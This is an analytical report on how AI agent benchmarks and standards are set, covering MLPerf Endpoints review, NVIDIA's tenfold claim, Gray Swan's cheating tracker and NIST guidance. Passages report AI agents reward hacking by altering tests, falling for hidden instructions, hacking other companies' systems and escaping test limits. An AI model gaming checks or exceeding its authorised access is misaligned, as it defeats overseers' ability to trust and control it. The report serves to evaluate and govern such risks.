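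On December 1, NVIDIA moved from reporting rules to tests by releasing Model Risk Bench, a set of testing tools it developed with Microsoft and partners from the alliance. NVIDIA and Microsoft wrote the list of risks the tools are based on. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm, has built that list into its own safety index, which ranks NVIDIA's models alongside its competitors'. NVIDIA therefore helped define the risks used to judge its own models.

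### How often agents cheat

An agent may also appear to finish a job without doing it, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might change the tests instead of fixing the program.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, began publishing cheating rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated as an agent, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company's researchers write and run the scenarios and keep them private.

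OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan aims for a cheating rate "very close to 0%" because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work. At 0.8%, an agent with 10,000 such chances would cheat about 80 times. The retailer can't apply this rate to all its refunds, though, because many may offer no tempting shortcut.

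CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, gives quite different figures. Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11%, the lowest in the test, and Grok had a rate of 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. In both tests, Claude was far less likely to cheat than Grok, so that comparison deserves some trust, but the percentages depend heavily on which situations the researchers chose.

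Gray Swan has a commercial interest in these results. It sells tools for attacking and monitoring AI systems, so alarming results could bring it business. In its company news, it also lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform, and OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in the cheating test. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, was already advising the company when he joined OpenAI's board.

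None of this shows that Gray Swan favoured its customers. Companies that pay for hostile testing may build better-behaved agents, and CheatBench also found a low rate for Claude. NVIDIA helped develop 12 of Gray Swan's new benchmarks, yet one of its models was the most vulnerable to hidden instructions, at 94.3%. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But because the scenarios are private, outsiders can't check whether everything Gray Swan counts as cheating really is cheating.

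### Fast decisions and missing review

Private evaluators can publish a test much sooner than a consortium can. Artificial Analysis and IBM launched ITBench-AA after about six months of joint work. MLCommons had yet to build a benchmark above the lowest level of its ladder almost a year after publishing the ladder. Gray Swan had results for GPT-6.2 Astra within weeks of the model's release.

These firms can also change a test quickly, because they don't have to persuade their competitors. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis had changed AA-AgentPerf's main result from agents per megawatt to a curve of throughput against speed. The curve is more informative, but buyers can't compare the new results with June's headline figures.

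These tests mostly lack a way for people outside the firm to challenge a decision. Artificial Analysis lets hardware providers check their own results for factual errors before publication, but this doesn't give rivals or buyers a say. AgentX is easier to challenge because its recordings, software and logs are public, although SemiAnalysis still decides whether to accept a correction.

Mistakes in private tasks are especially hard to find. Outsiders discovered the faults in τ-bench's airline tasks because the tasks were public. Similar faults in a private test could distort its scores for years. A firm could reduce this risk by letting an independent reviewer examine the tasks under a confidentiality agreement, which would still keep them out of training data.

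## How results are reviewed, published and used in product launches

Gray Swan can publish a score within weeks because it needs no outside approval. MLPerf has traditionally made vendors wait while their competitors inspect a result, and it restricts what vendors may claim afterwards. MLPerf Endpoints, which now includes the agent test, lets vendors choose when to publish. In November 2026, NVIDIA used this freedom to announce a result that had not yet passed review.

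### The precedent from the 1980s

In the 1980s, database vendors advertised how many transactions their systems could process per second. Many based their figures on DebitCredit, a test modelled on a bank's tellers, which the database researcher Jim Gray and colleagues published in 1985. Nobody enforced the test's rules, so vendors ran easier versions, for example by leaving out the network of terminals a real bank would need. Computer makers had a similar dispute over MIPS, the millions of instructions a processor carries out per second. MIPS is a poor guide to speed when one processor needs more instructions than another to do the same job.

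In 1988, database and computer companies founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), and workstation makers founded what became the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). The TPC requires a vendor to publish a full report on the tested system, including its price. An independent auditor approved by the TPC checks the result before publication, and competitors can challenge it afterwards. SPEC relies more on its members, who review one another's results. Its detailed rules for a server-power benchmark cover, for example, manual intervention during a run and the optimisation settings a vendor may use. Both bodies have fair-use rules on how companies advertise their scores.

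At MLPerf, competitors review results, as they do at SPEC, and submitters must disclose enough for others to reproduce their results, as they must at the TPC. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* serve as its fair-use rules. AnandTech's *MLPerf Inference v1.0* reports that MLPerf also adopted SPEC's software for measuring a whole system's power use, for optional use by submitters. About 800 of that round's roughly 2,000 results included power data, and most of those 800 came from one company, Krai.

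MLPerf has not adopted the TPC's price requirement. In Nutanix's *New Gold Standard Metrics for AI Performance Click into APIs* (2026), David Kanter, the head of MLPerf, explains that the total cost of owning a system is hard to standardise because it depends on factors such as the data centre's location and the local price of electricity. MLPerf's results therefore lack cost information the retailer needs, since a system that runs its refund agent twice as fast is a bad purchase if it costs three times as much.

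### From the test machine to the results page

Suppose a chip maker wants to enter a new system in the agent test. It has to be a member of MLCommons or one of its approved test partners. Its engineers run the recorded conversations at several different loads and put the logs, the settings and a description of the hardware in a folder. A program then checks the folder automatically. According to MLCommons, its main requirements are:

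- The folder contains between 7 and 32 measured points, with at least one in each of four ranges of load.
- Each run lasts long enough and completes enough requests, and the completed and failed requests add up to the number sent.
- Every point uses the same data, and the accuracy score meets its target.
- Submissions to the Standardized division, which NVIDIA entered, include source code.

The rule on ranges stops a vendor from showing only the load at which its system does best, but seven points can still leave wide gaps. If the points run from 1 to 1,024 simultaneous requests and increase by a constant ratio, each has about three times the load of the one before. Kanter told Nutanix that drawing the curve in steps prevents vendors from misrepresenting performance by 20% to 30%.

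The program checks the logs and scores that the vendor supplies, so it can catch a missing file or inconsistent numbers. A person has to read the code to find a forbidden shortcut in the software.

In MLPerf's fixed rounds, competitors review each vendor's submission. Half an hour after the deadline, every submitter gets a summary of everyone's results. Submitters can also inspect all the code, while the public sees nothing at this stage. MLPerf ranks submitters by number of results and pairs them off from the top, so the two companies with the most results review each other. Anyone who objects to a submission must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break.

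Submitters spend the first week filing objections, the second deciding them and the third fixing faults. If they can't agree, they vote. Each organisation has one vote, and a simple majority decides yes-or-no questions. A company may vote on an objection to its own result, which MLPerf openly accepts because the company's competitors vote too. Ties are broken by a neutral chair, or by a random number generator if no neutral chair is available.

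Competitors make good reviewers because they understand the code and gain from finding a fault, but they have less to gain when many of them sell the same chips. For example, Koparkar counts 20 partner organisations that entered NVIDIA-based systems in the MLPerf Training round of November 2026. A cloud company that rents out NVIDIA's chips has little reason to look for problems in NVIDIA's submission.

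The committee's deliberations and votes are confidential, so buyers can't find out what objections were raised to a published result. The committee may also accept a result with a fault that changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect how competitors rank, as long as the submitter corrects the fault next time.

A company can withdraw any of its results until the Wednesday of the third week. By then it has known its rivals' results for more than two weeks, so it can quietly remove an embarrassing one. It may also be able to improve a result. According to Kanter's slides on an earlier version of the process, submitters could borrow certain settings from each other during the review and resubmit.

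In the fourth week, MLCommons publishes all the remaining results and their code at the same time. The process takes 26 days from submission. A member who finds a serious fault later can still object, and if at least four MLPerf chairs think the objection has merit, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest.

### Divisions, categories and review status

Buyers can use the division label on a result to judge what kind of comparison it supports. MLPerf's fixed rounds have two main divisions. In the Closed division, according to MLCommons, every company must use the same model as the reference version, so differences in the results come from the hardware and software. In the Open division, a company may retrain the model or replace it. The Standardized division in Endpoints probably has the same purpose as Closed.

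MLPerf also sorts systems by whether anyone can buy them:

- **Available** systems have a price, and at least one outside customer has already bought or rented one. For the largest systems, the rules still allow a wait of a few months and a limited supply.
- **Preview** systems must go on sale in time for the next round, or for the first round after 140 days if that is later. If the vendor doesn't then resubmit the system with equal or better performance, MLPerf marks the earlier result as invalid.
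- **Research, development or internal** systems include prototypes and machines that a company keeps for its own use.

The third label is the review status. The messaging guidelines recognise verified and unverified results, and Endpoints has added provisional ones:

| Status | What has happened | What the vendor writes |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The result passed MLCommons' review | It may call the result "verified" or "official" |
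| Provisional | The result is public, but the review is not finished | NVIDIA's footnote warns that the result could change |
| Unverified | Someone ran the benchmark without submitting the result for review | It must put "unverified" next to every score and repeat the warning in a footnote |

Vendors often calculate further figures from a verified result, but these don't count as verified. In July, CoreWeave reported a verified output of 441,740 tokens per second on 68 chips. It also advertised 6,496 tokens per second per chip, and had to label this figure unverified even though it is just the first number divided by 68. The rule is useful because a vendor can choose what to divide by, such as chips, watts or dollars, and will prefer whichever makes its product look best.

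The labels don't prevent a company from publishing a headline that is broader than its result. CoreWeave announced in a headline that it "leads" the benchmark with DeepSeek-R1, but a summary on the same page narrows this to the highest output per chip among companies that used the same NVIDIA system.

Anyone can report a misleading claim to MLCommons. If the executive director and the working group's chairs agree that it breaks the guidelines, the vendor has three business days to take it down. MLCommons can also criticise the vendor publicly, ban it from future submissions or, after repeated violations, permanently mark its results as non-compliant. These penalties matter to a company that depends on MLPerf results for its sales, but news coverage of a product launch will have repeated the claim before the three days are up.

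### Publishing in time for a launch

MLPerf's inference results used to come out only twice a year, while the software that runs the models improves much faster. Nutanix quotes an analysis by Steve McDowell of NAND Research, who found that NVIDIA's GB300 systems produced 2.77 times as much output per chip on one reasoning test as they had in their first results six months earlier. Almost all of the gain came from software. A buyer who relied on the older figure would have badly underestimated the system.

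Endpoints accepts results at any time, so a vendor can publish a basic curve and add points to it as its software improves. MLCommons names SPEC and the TPC as models for this approach. Writing the tests is still slow because, as Kanter told theCUBE, the members have to negotiate what to include until they reach consensus.

MLCommons presented the new schedule as a marketing advantage. Kanter (2026) told the MLCommons community in *MLPerf Endpoints Session at GTC on March 19th at noon* that organisations could publish results whenever they wanted, such as for a conference or launch event. MLCommons adds that vendors can put the results in launch material and buyers can ask for scores in tenders.

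The message was an invitation to the benchmark's first public demonstration, at NVIDIA's GTC conference. AMD, Google, Intel and Krai supplied results alongside NVIDIA, so the demonstration was more than an NVIDIA promotion. AMD, which had helped define the workloads and rules, acknowledged that a benchmark's design increasingly affects which systems buyers shortlist and purchase (AMD, 2026). GTC gave MLCommons a large audience of potential buyers, but it also meant that MLCommons, which promises neutrality, introduced its new test at an event run by one of the main competitors.

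Some buyers already insist on MLPerf scores. Kanter told Nutanix about an executive at a large American bank who won't meet vendors that don't have them. Kanter has an interest in telling this story, but the practice makes sense for a bank that spends millions on equipment.

Rolling submissions give buyers newer figures but also let vendors choose when they are compared. In a fixed round, all vendors have the same deadline and their results appear together. Under the new system, a vendor can publish when its software is at its best and compare itself with a rival's six-month-old result. The rival can respond with a new result, but probably after the launch. A vendor can also keep testing privately until it wins, and nobody will notice that it hasn't submitted because there is no deadline.

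The retailer can undo most of this in a tender by asking every bidder for results from the same month. People who read only the launch announcements can't request this, so the fixed rounds were fairer to them.

In the fixed rounds, submitters couldn't publish results until the official date, after review had ended. In version 1.0 of Endpoints, provisional results go on the public site before their review is finished, though MLCommons promised that vendors would be able to publish "peer-reviewed, audited results at any time" with the review requirements fully intact. Part of the gain in speed therefore comes from letting vendors advertise results before they pass review.

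### NVIDIA's tenfold claim

MLCommons published the Endpoints results for Vera Rubin on November 9, 2026. NVIDIA announced them a week later, on the same day as the new MLPerf Training results and during SC26, a supercomputing conference. It turned the comparison with GB300 on Kimi K3 into its main claim, "over 10x" the throughput per kilowatt. A footnote from NVIDIA gives the power and the number of accelerators behind the claim, along with the speeds:

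| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Total output (tokens per second) | 41,414.2 | 2,210.4 |
| Power (kW) | 100.89 | 60 |
| **Output per kilowatt** | **410.5** | **36.8** |
| Accelerators (AI chips) | 32 | 48 |
| Output per accelerator | 1,294 | 46 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Review status | Provisional | Verified |

Dividing 410.5 by 36.8 gives about 11, so NVIDIA's arithmetic is right. The company could have chosen a larger figure. Vera Rubin's total output was 19 times as high, and because it used fewer accelerators, its output per accelerator was 28 times as high. Output per kilowatt is also a sensible measure for a data centre that can't get more electricity.

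The power figures are less clear. NVIDIA calls them "provisioned" power in the text and "operating" power in the footnote. Provisioned power normally means the amount set aside for a system, which can differ from what it uses. The GB300 figure is a round 60 kW for 48 accelerators, or 1.25 kW each. But Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* lists a GB300 chip at 1.4 kW, so 48 of them at full power would need about 67 kW, not counting other equipment. For Vera Rubin, the figure in the footnote is 3.15 kW per accelerator, well above the 2.3 kW that Hardwareluxx gives for the chip.

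One possible explanation is that the GB300 accelerators were running below full power, since they were handling only one request each on average. If the 60 kW figure is too low, the true ratio is higher than 11, and the error makes NVIDIA's new product look worse than it is. However, MLCommons' messaging guidelines forbid submitters to compare performance per watt unless they measured the power with MLPerf's own method. If these power figures are allowances and not measurements, the claim breaks that general rule, unless Endpoints has a separate rule.

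#### How the cut-off affects the ratio

The ratio also depends on the minimum of 50 tokens per second, which Vera Rubin's run exceeded by only 0.4. If the minimum had been 51, the same GB300 run would still have qualified, but NVIDIA would have had to use another Vera Rubin run, probably one with fewer requests and a lower total output. If it had been 49, a GB300 run with more requests might have qualified and raised the older system's total output.

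The next table shows how this could work. The middle row uses NVIDIA's real results. In each of the other rows, one figure is invented, marked with an asterisk:

| Minimum per user | Vera Rubin, output per kW | GB300, output per kW | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 410.5 | 43* | 9.5 |
| 50 | 410.5 | 36.8 | 11.1 |
| 51 | 300* | 36.8 | 8.1 |

A vendor can look at both curves before it picks the minimum, so it can pick one that its new system only just meets. Nothing suggests that NVIDIA chose 50, a natural round number, for this reason. Still, a buyer should ask for the ratio at several minimums and on more than one model. According to an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page, the gain was between 5 and 10 times across the three models tested, so the headline figure comes from the top of the range.

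"Tokens per second per user" can be calculated in two ways. MLCommons' checking program divides total output by the number of simultaneous requests. By that calculation, Vera Rubin gave each user 40.4 tokens per second and GB300 gave 46.1, so neither reached 50. NVIDIA's higher figures are averages of what it calls end-to-end interactivity. The difference may come from the simulated pauses for tools, when a conversation is open but the model isn't producing anything. A retailer that writes "at least 50 tokens per second per user" into a tender would need to specify which calculation it means.

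#### From the footnote to the headline

NVIDIA's general announcement simplified the claim in its technical post. In the technical post, both systems meet the same minimum speed. In the announcement, Koparkar writes that Vera Rubin achieved its gain "at the same response speed", although GB300 was about 12% faster for each user. She calls the Kimi K3 result provisional when she describes it, but not when she gives the tenfold gain in her opening paragraphs. She gives the numbers of accelerators only in the small print under the chart. The guidelines require a comparison to state differences in chip count and verification status in the main text, a table or a figure.

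NVIDIA has published very different performance gains for the same two generations of hardware. Hardwareluxx reports that the company claimed 2.5 to 3.7 times the performance in MLPerf Inference v6.1, which works out at roughly 1.5 to 2.3 times per watt of chip power. At GTC, NVIDIA claimed three times the performance per watt, and one of its executives later presented a 67-fold gain in throughput on agent workloads. These figures could all be accurate, because they describe different work under different conditions. Long agent conversations may well suit the new system better than older tests do. A buyer who knows only a headline figure such as "ten times" can't tell which of these gains to expect.

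As of early December 2026, neither NVIDIA nor MLCommons appears to have announced that the Vera Rubin result has passed review. A correction of a few per cent wouldn't bring the ratio below ten, because the output per kilowatt would have to fall by more than 10%. The review matters more for checking whether the software followed the rules, and buyers were reading the claim before anyone had finished checking it.

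### Results that vendors never submit

Vendors choose which models and systems to enter, so published tables have gaps. The checking program for Endpoints requires results across the whole range of loads, which prevents a vendor from omitting the loads where its system performs poorly. A submission can cover just one model, though, so the vendor can still leave out all results for other models.

Gaps like this make it easy to win. Koparkar says NVIDIA "swept" every test in MLPerf Training v6.1, but she also says that only NVIDIA's platform had results on all of them, so no other platform could have swept the round. She writes that Vera Rubin leads on all of the agent test's benchmarks, but she compares it only with NVIDIA's own GB300 and doesn't say how many other companies took part in version 1.0, so readers can't tell how many rivals it beat, if any.

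Only five companies supplied results for the March demonstration, although MLCommons had more than 30 supporting organisations, including Dell, Oracle and Red Hat. The number of supporters is therefore a poor guide to how many systems a buyer will be able to compare.

The training results show how quickly useful comparisons run out. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* lists the largest system that used each type of chip:

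| Chip | Accelerators in the largest entry |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB300 | 10,240 |
| Google TPU7x | 8,192 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 1,024 |
| AMD Instinct MI355X | 128 |

Hardwareluxx couldn't compare the largest systems because not all of them ran the same tests. It found only one clean three-way comparison, between entries with eight accelerators each on a test for adapting a Llama model. Two of the three chips came from AMD, and the third was NVIDIA's H200, which is older than the GB300. AMD's chips were clearly faster, but this result doesn't show how they compare with the NVIDIA systems now on sale.

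Vendors know their own results before they decide whether to publish them, so the results they leave out are likely to be worse on average than the ones they publish. But a missing result isn't proof of a bad one. Entering a test takes expensive engineers and scarce machines, and a smaller company may prefer to use both for its customers.

Buyers can fill some of these gaps themselves. If the retailer requires every bidder to submit a verified result for the same model, at the same minimum speed and with measured power, a vendor has to either provide one or explain why it won't. A single retailer may not have enough buying power for this, but a large bank or a government probably does. Once MLCommons publishes the results, smaller buyers can use them too.

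## How workshops set agendas and feed official standards

Buyers can ask bidders for results only on tests that exist. People often decide which tests to build at workshops, long before any vendor has a score to advertise, and the question the organisers ask can limit what a test covers.

### From one question to a maturity ladder

MLCommons' maturity ladder goes back to the Agentic Reliability Evaluation Summit of May 2025. MLCommons hosted it with the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, the funder Schmidt Sciences, France's national metrology laboratory (LNE) and the AI Verify Foundation, which develops AI testing tools in Singapore. Thirty-four organisations attended, including AI developers, large software companies, start-ups, government safety institutes and civil society groups.

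MLCommons asked one question: which tests would a decision-maker want before launching an agent in 2026 to handle orders or refunds? The agent would be able to take only "limited actions".

In June, MLCommons named 23 organisations that would help develop a standard for agent reliability. Five were universities, 14 were companies, and the other four were LNE, the AI Verify Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Nasscom. Six of the companies develop AI models (Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and three sell tools for testing or monitoring AI (Advai, Arize AI and Patronus AI). The other five are Intel, Qualcomm, Salesforce, ServiceNow and McKinsey's AI consultancy, QuantumBlack. MLCommons said the group included "major enterprise deployers". These companies surely use agents, but all 14 also sell AI technology or advice about it, and none is a retailer, an airline or a bank.

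Some organisations on this list had no visible part in the result. For example, the ladder, which came out that December, has no authors from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The framing of the question lasted longer. In June, MLCommons restricted the work to "limited actions within structured contexts", and the ladder's first version has a similar scope:

| In the summit's question | In the ladder | What has to wait |
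|---|---|---|
| A launch in 2026 | Tasks that are closest to the market come first | Rare but dangerous uses |
| Limited actions, such as a refund | The first tasks are ones where the deployer can undo or compensate for a mistake | The most serious uses |
| The person asking is launching the product | The principles cover agents that serve the organisation running them | Agents that work for the customer |

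There are other reasons for some of the ladder's choices, chiefly the cost of building tests, so the question may not have caused all of them. One advantage of the narrow question is that it led in seven months to a document that outsiders could criticise.

But the agents that alarmed the public in 2026 had far more freedom than an agent that issues refunds. OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A benchmark built around orders and refunds would probably have missed that risk.

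### A workshop that produced a research agenda

On October 14, 2025, the Brookings Institution, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley held a workshop on how to measure agents well enough to govern them. Experts from government, universities, civil society and industry attended in Washington or online. Tabassi and colleagues don't name the participants in their recap, so readers can't tell how many worked for vendors.

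The recap reports no agreed definition of an agent and no draft standard. Its firmest conclusion is that benchmarks can't replace trials in realistic conditions, such as a controlled pilot with real users, followed by monitoring once the agent is in use. Tabassi and colleagues say the field is at a "Wright Brothers" stage, in which demonstrations are impressive but agents aren't reliable enough for daily use.

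Tabassi and colleagues list 15 areas for further research, and some of these raise doubts about tests that companies already use. τ-bench has a language model play the customer, but they consider current simulations poor proxies for real people. They leave open whether researchers should improve the simulations or find a way to test agents without them. Agents that remember individual users are also hard to score. If a refund agent adapts to each customer, a single score no longer describes how it treats any of them. Most benchmarks also cover minutes or hours of work, while some forecasters expect agents to work alone for a week within a few years.

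Another open question is who will pay for outside evaluation. Tabassi and colleagues doubt that grants alone can sustain independent testers and auditors. If grants aren't enough, more testers will depend on income from the companies they evaluate, as AIUC's auditors already do.

At its workshop, MLCommons asked what a company would need for a launch it already had in mind, while the Brookings organisers asked what nobody could yet measure. The Brookings approach gives vendors less opportunity to shape a test around their products, but it gave the retailer nothing to use when choosing an agent. The organisers planned further meetings at Carnegie Mellon in spring 2026 and at Berkeley in the autumn, and wanted more deployers and legal scholars to take part.

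### Agents' Last Exam

Berkeley RDI, a research centre, also runs a large conference and a benchmark. Its newsletter, *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), advertised the Agentic AI Summit for August 1 and 2 and gave an expected attendance of more than 5,000, up from about 2,000 the year before. The programme had more than 200 speakers, including academics, founders, executives and investors, which suggests a mixture of research and business. A standard ticket cost $499. The newsletter mentions event sponsors but doesn't name them.

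A ticket costs far less than a vote at MLCommons, but it gives the buyer no say over a test. People who want a say can write tasks for the centre's benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. More than 300 experts from over 100 institutions have contributed more than 1,500 tasks covering 55 occupations that don't involve physical work.

Each task is a real project that a human expert has already completed. The expert supplies a reference result and a marking scheme, and the agent can click, type, write scripts or browse the web to complete the task. A program then marks the result. One strength of this approach is that people who know the work set the standard. But because the program checks only the result, an agent could succeed after doing something its user never authorised.

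Berkeley RDI plans to expand the exam to 5,000 tasks by the end of 2026. It offers contributors co-authorship on the resulting papers and intends to submit the work to a Nature-family journal. Co-authorship is a good incentive for academics but probably a weak one for people in other jobs, such as managing a shop's returns desk.

OpenAI used the exam when it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, and Berkeley RDI describes the exam as the launch's primary external evaluation. On the public leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, averaged 53.6 points out of 100 and fully passed 30.6% of the tasks. If a full pass is worth 100 points, the agent averaged about 33 on the remaining tasks. The full-pass rate matters more than the average to a deployer who needs finished work.

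These results come from 152 tasks, about a tenth of the full exam. Even if the tasks were a random sample, chance alone would make the pass rate uncertain by about seven percentage points in either direction.

Berkeley RDI's claim that passing "means an agent can actually do the job" goes further than the evidence. Nine months earlier, the Brookings workshop that UC Berkeley co-hosted had treated predicting real-world performance as an unsolved problem.

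The launch let OpenAI point to a university's test instead of its own, and Berkeley RDI could use the publicity to recruit contributors in the same newsletter issue that advertised the conference. A benchmark can become a de facto standard this way. No authority chose Agents' Last Exam, but once a leading developer features it in a launch, customers may ask rivals for their scores. A vendor's own conference can also provide such publicity, as NVIDIA's did for MLPerf Endpoints.

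### NIST's preference for industry-led standards

In the United States, the main official body for this work is NIST. It launched an initiative on agents on February 17, 2026, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars, and NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) explains what each involves:

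- **Standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines. Companies can draw on these when they write the standards themselves. NIST also works to keep the United States influential in international standards bodies.
- **Protocols.** NIST looks for obstacles that stop agents from connecting to one another, while the National Science Foundation funds open-source work.
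- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security tests that could help consumers compare products.

NIST says it worries that companies will adopt agents slowly if they can't trust them to be reliable or to work together. It also wants to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Letting industry lead makes sense where companies have most of the expertise, and rules written without them could be out of date by the time they are published. But vendors can send staff to every meeting, and the people their agents affect, such as a shopper waiting for a refund, have no representative unless somebody invites one.

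In January, NIST's CAISI asked developers, deployers and security researchers how attackers threaten agents, how to assess an agent's security, and whether the environment it runs in can be monitored or restricted. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reports that CAISI also wanted examples of real deployments. Anyone could reply for free, so the retailer could take part more cheaply than by joining a consortium.

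CAISI also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on what helps or hinders AI adoption. Participants had to apply by March 20. In *Help Shape AI Adoption in Healthcare, Finance, and Education* (2026), the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates US standards work, encouraged applications from people with concrete examples of success or failure. The sessions covered only healthcare, finance, and education, so the retailer had no session of its own.

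### A draft guide to running benchmarks

NIST published its main guidance on evaluation 18 days before the agent initiative. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, which covers both language models and agent systems. The draft explains how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. It is mainly about measuring what a system can do, but many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness.

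The draft reflects CAISI's experience evaluating models with leading US AI organisations, so developers had influenced it before the public saw it. NIST then took comments until March 31, inviting them from procurement specialists and business decision-makers as well as technical staff.

CAISI said it didn't plan to publish the feedback, though it warned that emails might be subject to disclosure. The public can see only the comments that their writers released. In one of these, the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a coalition of civil rights and civil society organisations praised NIST's effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and suggested ways to expand it. The privacy group EPIC lists the letter among its own comments. People outside NIST can't tell from this record what vendors asked for or whether NIST accepted their requests.

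NIST handled an earlier project more openly. In 2025 it published an outline for a "zero draft" on AI testing, a preliminary text meant to help start formal standards work. It said submissions on the outline would become part of the public record.

### What NIST had issued by December 2026

NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of AI 800-2. Its other publications on evaluation and testing in 2026 include:

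| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of test results | Published |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after deployment | Published |
| AI 200-2 | Designing tests for a particular organisation, including tests of agents | Draft; comments closed October 6 |
| Incident practices | Agents that break their limits during training or testing | Published October 16 |
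| SP 2400-801 | Measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives people | Draft; comments close February 22, 2027 |

None of these appears to set a pass mark for a commercial agent. They give organisations methods and let them set their own requirements. For example, AI 200-2 sets out a four-stage way to build a custom assessment. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) likens this assessment to an athletic contest in its title. The organisation decides what it wants to know, then picks "events" that produce the evidence. The retailer might choose a day of simulated returns as one event and a set of fraudulent refund requests as another, but it would have to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

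Some of these documents did grow out of meetings and industry groups. NIST based AI 800-4 on workshops with practitioners and a review of the literature. It also has a consortium of its own, and one of that consortium's task groups commented on the incident practices before publication. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes ten recommendations, such as limiting an agent's network access to an approved list and planting decoys that reveal when it has gone out of bounds. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI.)

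The recommendations also ask developers to voluntarily report incidents and near misses to the government. A developer whose agent escapes a test could therefore report to two voluntary systems, this one and the industry's proposed SAFE exchange.

NIST's work on agent identity has reached the stage of design principles. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission to act.

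CAISI has become a weaker partner for this work. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

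AP also reports that the center has stopped publishing its research. It issued guidance in October and November, though, so the change seems to affect its findings about particular AI systems more than its advice on method. A guide to good testing helps buyers like the retailer, but they would learn more from a government report that named the agents that failed.

In September, AI companies agreed with the White House to set voluntary standards and work with independent auditors. The auditors will need criteria, and if NIST doesn't provide them, consortia and private firms are the most likely to.

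### ISO writes the requirement and MLCommons the test

MLCommons says that standards bodies such as ISO set the broad direction, objectives and qualitative requirements, and that benchmark organisations like itself turn these into precise measurements. It gives ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, as an example of a standard that sets objectives and procedures. MLCommons describes itself as "extremely active" in ISO work, including the 42119 series on AI testing and assurance.

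MLCommons explains the need for measurement by comparing an AI model with a bridge. An engineer can approve a bridge's design with confidence because the bridge doesn't change each time a car crosses it. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so even after approving its design, somebody has to keep measuring what it does under varied conditions.

A formal standard might, for instance, require a company to verify that its refund agent stays within its authority. A benchmark organisation would test this by writing thousands of refund requests, including some the agent should refuse, and counting the payments the agent should not have made.

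The pass mark is difficult to set. For a shop that handles 10,000 refunds a month, a 99% requirement allows 100 mistakes and a 99.9% requirement allows ten. MLCommons itself asks how many nines a system needs before anyone should trust it to inspect an oil pipeline. The answer depends on how much harm people will accept, so choosing the number is part of the real decision rather than a technical detail to fill in later. National members vote on ISO standards, while MLCommons lets companies, but not consumer charities, buy a vote. If ISO leaves the number to the benchmark, the people affected by the mistakes may have less influence over it than they had over the general requirement.

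MLCommons supports its case with the New Car Assessment Program, which publishes safety ratings for cars. In one large market, it says, the share of vehicles with five stars rose from almost nothing to more than 86% over several decades. This is good evidence that published ratings can change an industry. But in the United States a government agency runs the crash tests, so the comparison supports government testing at least as well as it supports a consortium that AI developers help to fund.

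For agents, this arrangement is still mostly a plan. MLCommons offers its AILuminate benchmarks as examples, but these test the security and product safety of generative AI. MLCommons has not yet built the agent benchmarks that would supply the measurements for an ISO requirement.

### The international guidance leaves agents out

Governments also use research conferences to develop guidance. In December 2025, CAISI hosted a meeting in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The guests were industry representatives, technical organisations and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network brings together government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

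The network published a list of agreed practices on February 13, 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says this preliminary consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft of AI 800-2. NIST had released that draft only two weeks earlier, and the public still had more than six weeks to comment on it.

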